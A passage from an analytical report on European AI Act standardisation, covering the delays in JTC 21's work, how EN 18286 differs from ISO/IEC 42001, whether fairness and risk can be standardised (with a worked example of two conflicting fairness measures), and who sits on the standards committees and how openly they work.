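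Some of the causes lay outside the committee. It started work on the request before legislators agreed on the final Act, so the Commission later had to revise its instructions. Because ISO/IEC 42001 was judged unsuitable, the committee had to write a separate quality management standard. The February 2025 review then found general faults in the drafts only two months before they were due.

The timetable was also unrealistic, given that European standards take six years on average. Standards have been late in other industries too. A 2022 EU regulation required makers of internet-connected radio equipment, such as smartphones and baby monitors, to protect it against cyberattacks from August 2024. The standards were late, so the Commission postponed the duty by a year. When it cited them in January 2025, it added restrictions. For example, a manufacturer could not rely on the presumption if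 its product let users go without a password.

A finished standard can also be held up before it gains legal force, as happened with cement. In 2021 CEN published EN 197-5 for cements with less clinker, the ingredient that causes most of cement's carbon emissions. It was not cited in the Official Journal, so manufacturers could not use it to obtain the EU's CE mark, although they could use the 2011 cement standard. Builders might therefore find the more polluting cement easier to buy.

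The radio case is the closer precedent for AI because most of the delay came before the standards were finished. EN 18286, the quality management standard, took four months to go from the end of its formal vote to the Official Journal. That is encouraging for the remaining drafts, though those on bias or human oversight may be harder to assess.

### Common specifications and the plan for faster standards

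Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" when the committee's standards are late, inadequate or do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. A company that follows these specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as under harmonised standards. Unlike with harmonised standards, a company that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least as good.

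The European Commission replied to the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay but had no plans to use this power. It preferred to support JTC 21 and perhaps publish guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if the committee delivered standards that failed the assessment.

The Commission has good reasons for this restraint. It would need much of the expertise it sought from the committee, and companies might resist rules they had no part in writing. Starting again could also take longer than waiting for the committee. But the power is useful even if the Commission never exercises it. Hennessy and Mügge use the phrase "shadow of hierarchy" for the influence of possible public intervention on private rule-making. A company that dislikes a clause in a draft has less reason to hold out for years if the Commission could eventually write a stricter one.

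In October 2026 the Commission proposed a reform of the whole European standards system that would cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four and give smaller companies more representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). These aims may conflict, since the JTC 21 presentation attributes the committee's delays partly to including many views and to inexperienced experts joining. Funding and training for new participants could reduce the conflict.

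Even the faster system would have been too slow for the AI Act's original timetable. The first request allowed 23 months for standards in all ten areas, but EN 18286 alone took about 41 months from that request to its citation. Legislators who want a law to rely on standards will have to either allow more time before its duties begin or request the standards before the law's text is settled. They requested the AI Act's standards before its text was settled, and still had to postpone the duties.

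## Whether contested qualities such as fairness and risk can be standardised

Postponing the duties gave the committees more time, but that only helps if they can turn the AI Act's requirements into standards. Once a committee has chosen the shape of a plug, anyone with a gauge can check whether a plug complies. But people who disagree about fairness or acceptable risk may disagree about what to measure, how much is enough and whose interests count. The Commission faced this problem when it considered using an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for the Act's quality management requirement.

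### ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023 for any organisation that provides or uses AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it without changes as *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). Under the standard, an organisation sets a policy and objectives for its AI work, assesses the risks, chooses controls, audits itself and corrects what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 possible controls, such as recording where data came from. The organisation can leave some out if it gives reasons.

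In May 2024 the European Commission's AI Office indicated that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the EU AI Act, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The Commission later told the Ombudsman that there were "foundational differences" between the standard and the Act in their concepts of risk and the purpose of their management systems. JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 to fill the gap.

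ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad. An organisation must identify the risks that would help or hinder its AI objectives, so an unexpectedly popular product could count as a risk. The draft of EN 18286 that CEN circulated for comment in October 2025 defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Harm includes injury to health, interference with fundamental rights, and damage to property or the environment. To judge the severity of harm to rights, a provider considers how many people it affects, whether it can be remedied, and whether the people at risk include children, but does not have to express severity as a number.

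| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 (October 2025 draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of risk | Effect of uncertainty, good or bad | Probability and severity of harm |
| Whose interests define it | The organisation's, though it must also assess consequences for individuals and societies | People whose health, safety or rights the system could harm |
| Purpose of the management system | Responsible AI work in pursuit of the organisation's objectives | Compliance with the AI Act |
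| What the organisation must show | Risk and impact assessments, and reasons for including or omitting controls | How it meets each essential requirement of the Act, and how it monitors systems after sale |
| Who can check | Internal auditors, and any outside certifier the organisation hires | Auditors, public authorities and, for some systems, independent assessment bodies |

The two standards still overlap heavily in their clauses on leadership, planning, staff, documents and audits, according to *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, slides by Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) for the British standards body BSI. The slides show no counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001 to the AI Act's requirements for a compliance strategy, reports of serious incidents and communication with authorities. One of ISO/IEC 42001's optional controls is a plan for telling users about incidents,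 which is a different duty from telling a regulator. EN 18286 also requires evidence about each AI system. A company that sells three systems could pass an ISO/IEC 42001 audit because it manages its AI work well overall, but EN 18286 requires it to show how each one complies.

BSI sells certification, so it benefits if companies think they need both standards. One of the slides also wrongly states that every provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need an outside assessment. The Act lets many providers assess their own systems.

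Suppose a company sells a system that ranks job applicants and tends to put women with career breaks near the bottom. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company must assess the effect on applicants and take it into account, but it sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and its managers approve whatever risk remains. Under the European draft, discrimination against these women is a harm even if it doesn't affect the company's objectives.

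The gap is narrower than the Commission's phrase suggests. A note in ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation choose a definition of risk that suits its field, and names ISO/IEC Guide 51 as a possible source. The European draft takes its definition of a hazard from the same guide. A company could therefore follow ISO/IEC 42001 with almost the same definition of risk as the Act, but it would not have to. The presumption of conformity applies to every company that follows a cited standard, even if the company defines risk in its own interest, so the Commission had good reason to reject this much freedom.

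A word like "risk" can connect groups much as a boundary object does, until someone has to enforce it. Managers, engineers and regulators could all say that they managed AI risk while meaning different things by it. These differences began to matter when an authority had to decide whether a particular company had done enough.

JTC 21's draft defines "quality" as meeting regulatory requirements, and notes that the general quality standard, ISO 9001, also includes customers' expectations. Naderi and colleagues point out that under this definition the word means little for a provider with no high-risk systems, because such a provider has few requirements to meet. According to CEN's scope statement, the final version is mainly for providers of high-risk systems.

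EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC announced with the words "This standard changes everything", establishes that harm to applicants counts. But a company cannot work out from a definition of harm how much risk of discrimination is acceptable.

### The sceptical argument

A sceptic could argue that no technical standard can properly answer that question:

1. A good standard needs settled practice to describe and a test that independent people can repeat.
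2. The fairness, safety and human oversight of AI systems have neither.
3. A standard for these qualities will therefore be vague, or it will present one side's choice as a technical rule.
4. A vague standard gives companies little guidance and authorities little to check, while a disguised choice is hard for the people it affects to challenge.
5. Standards bodies should therefore not try to standardise these qualities, at least for now.

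Much of the evidence for the second premise comes from *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026), a white paper that defends standards. An AI model can give different answers to the same input. Its behaviour depends on data that the provider may not control, and a small change in the test data can sharply reduce its performance. Providers also keep updating models after testing them. Bisconti and Galisai add that bias depends on context, so a single score cannot capture it.

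Solow-Niederman supports the third premise in *Can AI Standards Have Politics?* (2023) with three cases, from the European Union, China and the United States. In each case, Solow-Niederman argues, people with political and economic incentives wrote the standards within particular institutions, so the results were neither objective nor neutral. This creates a dilemma for governments, which are drawn to standards because they seem to offer a single best method that works everywhere. That appeal weakens once people see the choices behind a standard.

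Cases from such different political systems are good evidence that the problem is not limited to Brussels. However, a political choice can produce a rule that people can check. A speed limit reflects a judgement about how many deaths are worth accepting for faster journeys, yet two police officers with working equipment will record the same speed for the same car. Disagreement about a value is a separate problem from the lack of a repeatable test, and the sceptical argument fails to distinguish them.

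The first premise is also too strong. Joseph Grinnell wrote recording rules before his collectors at the Berkeley museum had developed a practice, but the group was small and he could correct their mistakes. The OSI committees also wrote specifications ahead of practice, but for a whole industry, and vendors struggled to follow them. Writing a standard ahead of practice is therefore possible but risky, especially when the people writing it cannot easily see how it is used.

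Some of the qualities in the second premise are also easier to test than they sound. To test human oversight, a company could insert 100 known errors into an AI system's recommendations and count how many its staff catch, and a laboratory could repeat the test with different staff. A count of 70 would be a usable measurement, although it would not show whether 70 is enough. The sceptic's case is strongest when it concerns the choice of measures and thresholds.

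### Fixing the process and leaving the threshold

One reply is that a standard can leave those choices to someone else. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), a brief by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and colleagues, concedes that standards may be unable to set accuracy measures and thresholds for every high-risk system. It recommends general requirements that make providers justify the ones they choose. A standard can treat human oversight the same way, by specifying how to select and test safeguards without listing the right ones for every product.

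Bisconti and Galisai propose general standards that would cover methods, documents and evidence for all AI systems, with standards for each sector adding the limits. A medical standard could set the minimum share of ill patients that a system must detect and the minimum share of healthy people it must clear. A railway standard could use some of the same test methods with different limits. This division makes sense because an error rate tolerable in content moderation could be unacceptable in diagnosis.

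Each layer of rules can leave the choice of limit to another. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A general standard might then require the provider to choose and justify an appropriate threshold, while EN 18286 defines quality as compliance with the Act. Unless a legislator, regulator or sector committee eventually sets a limit, the provider will in effect set its own. Two companies could follow the same procedure carefully and still set different limits. Even so, a written justification gives an authority specific reasoning to challenge.

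Bisconti and Galisai also argue that a test of an AI system can be repeatable without producing identical outputs each time, as long as the property it measures stays stable. A laboratory would first fix the software versions and the sources of randomness to get a baseline. It would then vary the conditions in a controlled way, to imitate real use, and report how much the result changed.

Suppose a laboratory runs a recruitment system twenty times, and each time the system selects between 78 and 82 per cent of the suitable applicants. A second laboratory that gets 80 per cent has reproduced the result, even if the system ranked some individuals differently. If the second laboratory gets 65 per cent, the system, the test or the instructions need attention.

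This is a reasonable definition of a repeatable test, and it removes one of the sceptic's main objections. But Bisconti and Galisai report no trials in which separate laboratories used the method. Laboratories can also get the same result from a test that measures the wrong thing. A test that uses only well-written CVs might give the same result every time without showing how the system treats applicants who write in a second language.

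Another reply is that a rough standard is better than none. Without one, as Bisconti and Galisai note, every provider has to invent its own proof of compliance, and assessors have to judge evidence they cannot easily compare. That is a good argument for a voluntary standard with no legal effect, but a harmonised standard also shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, so a weak test for bias would protect a company as much as a good one. A rejected applicant could then be worse off than with no standard, because without one the company would have to defend its own method. One safeguard is to state in a rough standard that it covers only part of a legal requirement, which limits the presumption of conformity to that part.

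### Two measures of fairness that conflict

Choosing a measure is hardest when two reasonable definitions of fairness conflict. For example, a recruitment system might select people to interview from two groups of 1,000 applicants each. Group A has 500 suitable applicants, while group B has only 200, perhaps because fewer people in group B had access to the right training.

One definition of fairness, *equal chances*, requires that suitable applicants have the same chance of selection in both groups, and that unsuitable applicants do too. Another, *equal reliability*, requires that selected applicants be equally likely to be suitable whichever group they come from. The table shows one set of results for group A and two possible sets for group B.

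| | Group A | Group B with equal chances | Group B with equal reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants selected | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Unsuitable applicants selected | 100 of 500 (20%) | 160 of 800 (20%) | 25 of 800 (3%) |
| Selected applicants who are suitable | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 320 (50%) | 100 of 125 (80%) |

When suitable applicants from both groups have the same chance of selection, four-fifths of the people selected from group A are suitable, but only half of those from group B. The company can close this gap by setting a higher bar for group B, but a suitable applicant from group B then has a 50 per cent chance of selection, compared with 80 per cent for a suitable applicant from group A.

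A little algebra shows that this is not just an unlucky choice of numbers. Let *p* be the proportion of a group who are suitable, *h* the proportion of suitable applicants whom the system selects, and *f* the proportion of unsuitable applicants whom it selects. Among the people selected, the ratio of suitable to unsuitable applicants is:

*p*/(1 − *p*) × *h*/*f*

If the chances are equal, *h* and *f* are the same for both groups, so *h*/*f* is 0.8/0.2, or 4. For group A, *p*/(1 − *p*) is 1, so the system selects four suitable applicants for each unsuitable one. For group B, it is one-quarter, so the system selects one suitable applicant for each unsuitable one. If *p* differs between the groups, these ratios must differ too, except in extreme cases such as a system that never selects an unsuitable applicant.

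Greater accuracy reduces the conflict. If the system selected 95 per cent of suitable applicants and only 1 per cent of unsuitable ones, about 99 per cent of those selected from group A would be suitable, and 96 per cent from group B. The gap would shrink from 30 percentage points to three. A standard that pushed companies towards more accurate systems would therefore help with fairness, though few recruitment systems are likely to be this accurate.

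A standard for such a test could define both measures, require companies to report them, and specify how many people the test must include. If a company measures an 80 per cent selection rate on 200 suitable applicants, the usual margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way. With only 20 suitable applicants, it is about 18 points, too wide to show much.

It is harder to standardise who counts as suitable. A company might rely on managers' ratings of people it hired earlier. If those managers underrated group B, the figure of 200 is too low and both fairness measures are wrong. A standard can require the company to record where the ratings came from and check them for signs of bias, but it cannot guarantee that the ratings were right.

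No test can show which measure should take priority. Suitable applicants from group B have reason to want equal chances. An employer may care more about equal reliability, and so may some members of group B, who might worry that employers will otherwise come to have less trust in the selection of group B applicants. Engineers on a standards committee can explain the conflict, but their expertise gives them no special authority to resolve it.

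If the committee requires one measure, it makes the choice for every company, whereas asking for "an appropriate measure" leaves the choice to each company. The committee could also require companies to report both results and state which one they prioritised and why. This would avoid both outcomes in the sceptic's third premise, because the requirement would be precise and the choice visible. An authority or court would still have to decide whether the company's priority was lawful.

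### When to fix a standard

Committees have to decide when to standardise as well as what. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, observe that AI standards are emerging unusually early, before engineers have developed stable norms. They study how courts use standards in cases about negligence and defective products. If courts treat an AI standard as evidence of what a careful company would do, a mistake in the standard could affect people's claims for compensation as well as companies' compliance with regulations.

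According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Brussels Regulatory Assertiveness Collides with Standards Development Process Diplomacy*, many argued that the European committee should pause until it was clear how the European standards would fit with those from the ISO and IEC committee on AI. Supporters of faster drafting replied that the work had to keep up with the AI Act.

Political aims can also change while a committee is drafting a standard. Yoo describes policymakers in the EU, the United States, Britain and Australia shifting their focus from preventing harm towards productivity and innovation. Legislators might soon consider a limit agreed under the earlier priorities too strict, while people at risk from the system might still consider it too lenient.

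Early standardisation can create extra work later, as ISO/IEC 42001 illustrates. Companies that adopted it soon after publication now need to do more if they want to rely on EN 18286. Much of what they built remains useful, though, because the two standards overlap heavily in how they organise management. The European draft includes an annex that matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. The AI bill of materials became outdated faster, and new fields for agents were soon being prepared.

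Waiting also has drawbacks, because companies will keep selling recruitment systems and testing them in their own ways. Their customers and auditors will get used to the largest suppliers' methods, which could become hard to replace before a committee has considered any alternative. Legislators can postpone the Act's duties, as they have already done, but applicants have less protection in the meantime.

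Committees can standardise some things now. The definitions of the two fairness measures will stay valid however much AI models improve, and an authority will always need to know which version of a system a company tested. Test data and lists of known attacks go out of date quickly, so they belong in separate documents that a committee can replace without revising the main standard. Engineers divide networks into layers for a similar reason.

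Thresholds also need their own timetable, because they depend on political decisions as well as on what the technology can do. For the recruitment system, a committee could now require companies to report both fairness measures and let employment regulators set the largest acceptable gap, which they could revise later. This works only if the regulators set a limit. Otherwise a company could record a large gap for years without anyone telling it to reduce it.

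## Who writes AI standards and who can watch them do it

If a committee chooses how companies must measure bias, rejected job applicants have an interest in who sits on it and why it chose that measure. Bowker and Star end *Sorting Things Out* with advice for people who design classifications, which also applies to standards. They say designers should recognise that a scheme balances the interests of several groups. Some terms work only because each group can read them differently, so designers should know where this ambiguity lies and protect it where necessary. Designers should also keep "voice retrievable", so that people can later find out who wanted a category and why. They should watch for exclusions too, especially by asking who decides what counts as "other".

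Bowker and Star's reason is political. When a scheme becomes part of invisible infrastructure, few people know that anyone made a choice, and the public is "de facto excluded from policy participation". A scheme is also easier to change if the reasons for it are on record. But they do not want everything to be visible, because their study of nurses showed that visibility can harm the people it exposes.

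This advice suggests what to look for in JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards: whose interests its members represent, whether an outsider can trace a clause to the people who wanted it, and who is missing from the committee. It does not specify how many seats each group should have or which papers the committee should publish.

### Two counts of one committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 people: those who mentioned the committee on LinkedIn, those whom other users' posts clearly described as members, and a few found through conference profiles and similar pages. The last row of the table is the remainder after subtracting the groups the Observatory reports.

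| Employer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies, most of which had only one person on the committee. But the Observatory found four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, and two from Amazon.

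According to the European Commission, however, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the committee's experts. This is based on a questionnaire that the committee's task group on inclusiveness sent to members in March 2025, asking about their nationality, gender and the interests they represent. The Commission does not give the number of replies, and outsiders cannot open the online platform that holds the results.

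The European Commission has no official figures of its own. In its January 2025 *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)*, it accepted that industry "still represents the majority of participants" and put the number of registered experts at more than 200. A year later it cited the questionnaire instead. Some of its officials can see the membership list on the platform, but the list shows only which national standards body nominated each expert, not who employs them.

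The two counts could differ even if they covered the same people, because the Observatory might list a self-employed consultant under "consultancies" while the consultant ticks "independent" on a questionnaire. The Observatory found that 65 of 143 people were outside corporations and consultancies. If all 65 fitted the questionnaire's non-industry categories, only seven of the 24 consultants would have to call themselves independent to make a majority of 72.

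Each method also misses people. Members who advertise their work are easier to find on LinkedIn, so consultants, who have a commercial reason to advertise, may be overrepresented. The Observatory saw no reason to assume such a bias, but it is plausible. A questionnaire about inclusiveness may get more replies from people who care about the subject than from engineers who are short of time.

The Observatory's count cannot establish that industry had a majority. If the committee had exactly 200 members and the Observatory correctly classified everyone it found, between 78 (39 per cent) and 135 (68 per cent) worked for corporations or consultancies, depending on who employed the 57 people it missed. Hennessy and Mügge's later figure of more than 1,000 experts would make the range much wider. The count does show that some companies had several people on the committee. The questionnaire could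 give a better picture of the overall mix if the committee published the number of replies, but percentages alone cannot show that ten experts share an employer.

### Who drafts and who votes

The number of members from each group may matter less than who writes the text. An officer on one national AI committee told the Observatory that about twenty people follow the work closely and at most five write. Kris Shrishak, who took part in standards work for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, said that drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it and so shape the draft that everyone else works on.

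National standards bodies cast the votes, and industry is heavily represented in them too. The Observatory found that industry made up more than half of the AI committee at AFNOR, the French body, and civil society 4 per cent. At BSI, the British body, two of 89 members came from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 members came from industry.

A multinational can join the national body of each country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries voicing very similar opinions, which looked like consensus, but they turned out to share a line manager. Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, also recalled experts from different countries defending comments from colleagues at the same company.

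The Observatory reports that participants in meetings hear only a speaker's name and country. This is a problem for the committee as well as for outsiders, because a chair judging whether there is consensus needs to know whether seven speakers represent seven interests or one.

Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, according to the Observatory. They had to present the position their national body had agreed on, so they could not simply vote as Microsoft wanted. But a delegation leader can influence that position while the national committee is discussing it, and one expert thought that even the way a delegation abstains could sway other countries.

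Large companies do not always get the standard they want. One of the Observatory's sources, an expert active in both the European and the international committee, described a "big push" from American technology companies to use ISO/IEC 42001 as the quality management standard for the AI Act. JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead, but the dispute delayed the start of that work by more than a year. In this case, the companies' numbers may have given them more influence over the timetable than over the result.

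The effort to catch up may have made it harder for newcomers to influence the text. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the technical boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of "already-active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then give final comments. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that some experts objected and that the committee's chair drew up a plan to take account of their concerns. Experienced people can probably write faster, but already-active experts tend to be those whose employers can spare them.

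### Money for groups outside industry

EU law requires the European standards bodies to make room for small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers. The EU funds one organisation to represent each of these interests. The European Commission gives these average amounts per year:

| Organisation | Represents | EU funding |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small businesses | €1.65 million |
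| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

The total is about €4.2 million, but it covers all European standards work, from toys to machinery, so only part pays for AI work. The Commission has also funded individual experts and offered grants to recruit people from universities, small firms and civil society.

The four organisations cannot vote, but some hold useful positions. ETUC, the European trade union confederation, leads the task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in every working group. ECOS mostly monitors the work. SBS leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, so it may have had more influence on EN 18286 than many companies did. However, small businesses include firms that sell AI systems, so their interests may differ from those of the people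 the systems assess.

Funding does not remove the other obstacles. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC said that gathering members' feedback while attending meetings was a full-time job. Someone from another non-profit needed nine months to get access to the documents. Participants usually join through a national standards body, which may charge a membership fee and offer newcomers little help. In a survey published in the European Commission's *Workstream 3 NSBs peer-review* (2024), eight of 14 member states had no contact person to help small firms, civil society or academics take part in national standards work.

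### What outsiders can read

Under CEN-CENELEC's rules, working documents "should not be made available" outside the organisations that cooperate in the work. Experts can read minutes and drafts on the platform, but the public cannot. The Commission cites data protection and copyright as the reasons.

A code of conduct also restricts what experts can say about each other. According to the Commission's fuller quotation of the rule, experts who use information that is not in the official minutes must reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants", but they may name someone who consents. The Observatory's shorter quotation makes the rule seem broader than it is. The rule may still discourage people from speaking. One non-profit expert believed that the confidentiality rules prevented any discussion of who was on the committee.

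Outsiders have some ways to follow the work. They can comment on a draft during its public enquiry or apply to join a national body. The committee has a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. In the autumn of 2024 its chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, published a "dashboard" of the standards in progress, which he called highly unusual for a standards committee. But these sources mostly cover timetables and topics. A reader of the November 2025 newsletter could learn that a working draft on managing bias was due in December, but not what its drafters disagreed about.

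#### The *Public.Resource.Org* ruling

The public has a stronger right to see finished standards. On 5 March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled for two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, which had asked the Commission for copies of several harmonised standards. The Court had already treated such standards as part of EU law in *James Elliott*, and it now held that an overriding public interest justified disclosing them.

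The Commission accepts that it must disclose a harmonised standard once the Official Journal has cited it. The Journal cited EN 18286 in October 2026, but people may still have to ask for a copy and wait. One applicant requested a list of standards on 31 May 2024, less than three months after the ruling, but had to file a second application in November and did not get a final answer until 2025 (European Commission, 2025).

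The Commission says the ruling does not cover drafts, experts' contributions or minutes, because these have no legal effect. It also argues that releasing them would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. The European Ombudsman reads the ruling more cautiously and points out that the Court took no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

For now, the public can obtain the text of a cited standard but not the history of how it was written. A rejected applicant's lawyer could eventually get a standard on bias and check whether a company had followed it, but could not find out whether anyone on the committee had proposed a different measure of fairness, or who had opposed it. Bowker and Star wanted designers to keep these voices retrievable.

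### The Ombudsman's inquiry

On 16 July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the Commission had not made the work on AI standards transparent, inclusive and accountable. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes and working documents, and to ensure that consultants declared their clients. It also asked for a better balance of interests on the committee.

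The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her opening letter, she argued that standards bodies would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about the design and use of high-risk AI, as well as technical ones. She put 13 questions to the Commission and asked to inspect documents, including a list of the members' names and affiliations.

The Commission replied on 12 February 2026. On 30 April Anjinho wrote that the reply had clarified how the Commission monitored the committee and tried to include more groups, but that transparency remained a problem. She asked for a meeting by mid-June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to make the standards bodies more open, and how it would handle requests for their documents.

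Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and was working to increase the participation of civil society. It also reviews the substance of each standard before approving it. But Anjinho encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to get the standards bodies to open up their procedures, and suggested ways to do so.

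The decision clears the Commission of maladministration but does not clear the committee of secrecy. The Ombudsman has no authority over CEN and CENELEC and cannot compel the Commission to follow her suggestions. The Observatory lost its main complaint but won backing for greater openness, the part of its complaint that Bowker and Star's advice most clearly supports.

### The Commission's defence

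The Commission first argues that CEN and CENELEC are private bodies whose structure and procedures are theirs to decide. This argument has some merit, but the Commission already requires them, under its current request, to report on how they ensure that different groups are represented. The Commission could ask for more openness when it extends or replaces that request, or through the wider reform it proposed in October 2026. CEN and CENELEC could refuse, but they would risk losing work that gives their standards legal force.

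The Commission also argues that standards need industry's expertise and that companies are their main users. A committee without people who build AI systems could easily write a test that nobody can carry out. That is a good reason to include many engineers, but it does not justify keeping their employers' names from outsiders.

The Observatory had suggested rules like those for the expert groups that advise the Commission on new laws, where members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replies that this rule would exclude every company that provides an AI system, depriving the committee of much of its expertise. This is a convincing objection to copying the rules in full, but a less convincing one to disclosure, since people can declare an interest and still take part. Medical journals, for example, publish the funding of a study's authors without banning researchers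 who receive money from drug companies.

The Commission says that publishing documents might also affect CEN-CENELEC's business model, and that this would have to be assessed first. The concern is reasonable for late drafts, because some customers might use a free draft instead of buying the standard, but it hardly applies to a list of members' employers. If data protection is the obstacle, the committee could publish the number of experts from each organisation without naming the experts.

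Publishing full minutes is harder to justify, because experts may be less willing to admit doubts or offer a compromise if their employers and competitors can read every remark. Bargaining might also move to private calls, and Shrishak already suspects that large companies settle much of it before the meeting. Committees could limit these problems by instead publishing each formal comment on a draft, the kind of organisation it came from, and their reason for accepting or rejecting it. Outsiders could then trace the history of a clause without a transcript.

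### Access at ISO, IEC and NIST

Civil society has less access to the international AI committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, than to its European counterpart. The four EU-funded organisations have no automatic right to take part, and Dornier estimated that joining would double the resources they need. When the committee met in Sydney from 20 to 24 October 2025, none of the contributors to the inclusiveness newsletter could attend in person, so they had to rely on the meeting's documents.

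When the Observatory wrote its report, a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA led some of its working groups. The Observatory also found named editors for seven of the international standards that JTC 21 was considering, and six of those editors represented companies. The only overall figures it could cite came from a 2004 study of ISO standards in general, in which industry and consultants made up half of the participants and non-governmental organisations 3 per cent. Those figures are too old to show who works on AI standards today, but the lack of newer ones supports the complaint about transparency.

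Countries with few experts are also at a disadvantage. The parent committee, JTC 1, has more than 4,500 experts from 47 national bodies, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2026). That is an average of about 96 per body, and most of ISO's roughly 170 members are not among the 47. The November 2025 newsletter listed more than thirty SC 42 documents that were finished, under way or planned, in at least six working groups. A country with a single AI expert can follow only a few of them. It has the same vote on a final draft as a country with fifty experts, but by then other countries' experts have written most of the text.

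Europe has a milder version of the same problem. ETUC reports that about 200 people from 22 European countries registered for JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025. CEN has 34 national members, so about a third had nobody registered.

NIST, the American standards agency, works more openly. It published drafts of its AI Risk Management Framework online and held public workshops. A small charity or a researcher in Kenya could comment without joining a national body or paying a fee. NIST received about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations before releasing the framework in January 2023. Anyone can read the finished framework for free, and people can request the agency's records under freedom of information law.

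But people who comment on a NIST draft do not get a vote. The agency decides what to change without needing consensus, so a new government can redirect its work more easily than an international committee's. Large companies can also afford to write longer and more detailed comments than charities can. NIST's framework carries no presumption of conformity, so European standards can affect a company's legal position more directly, even though the public can see less of how they are written.
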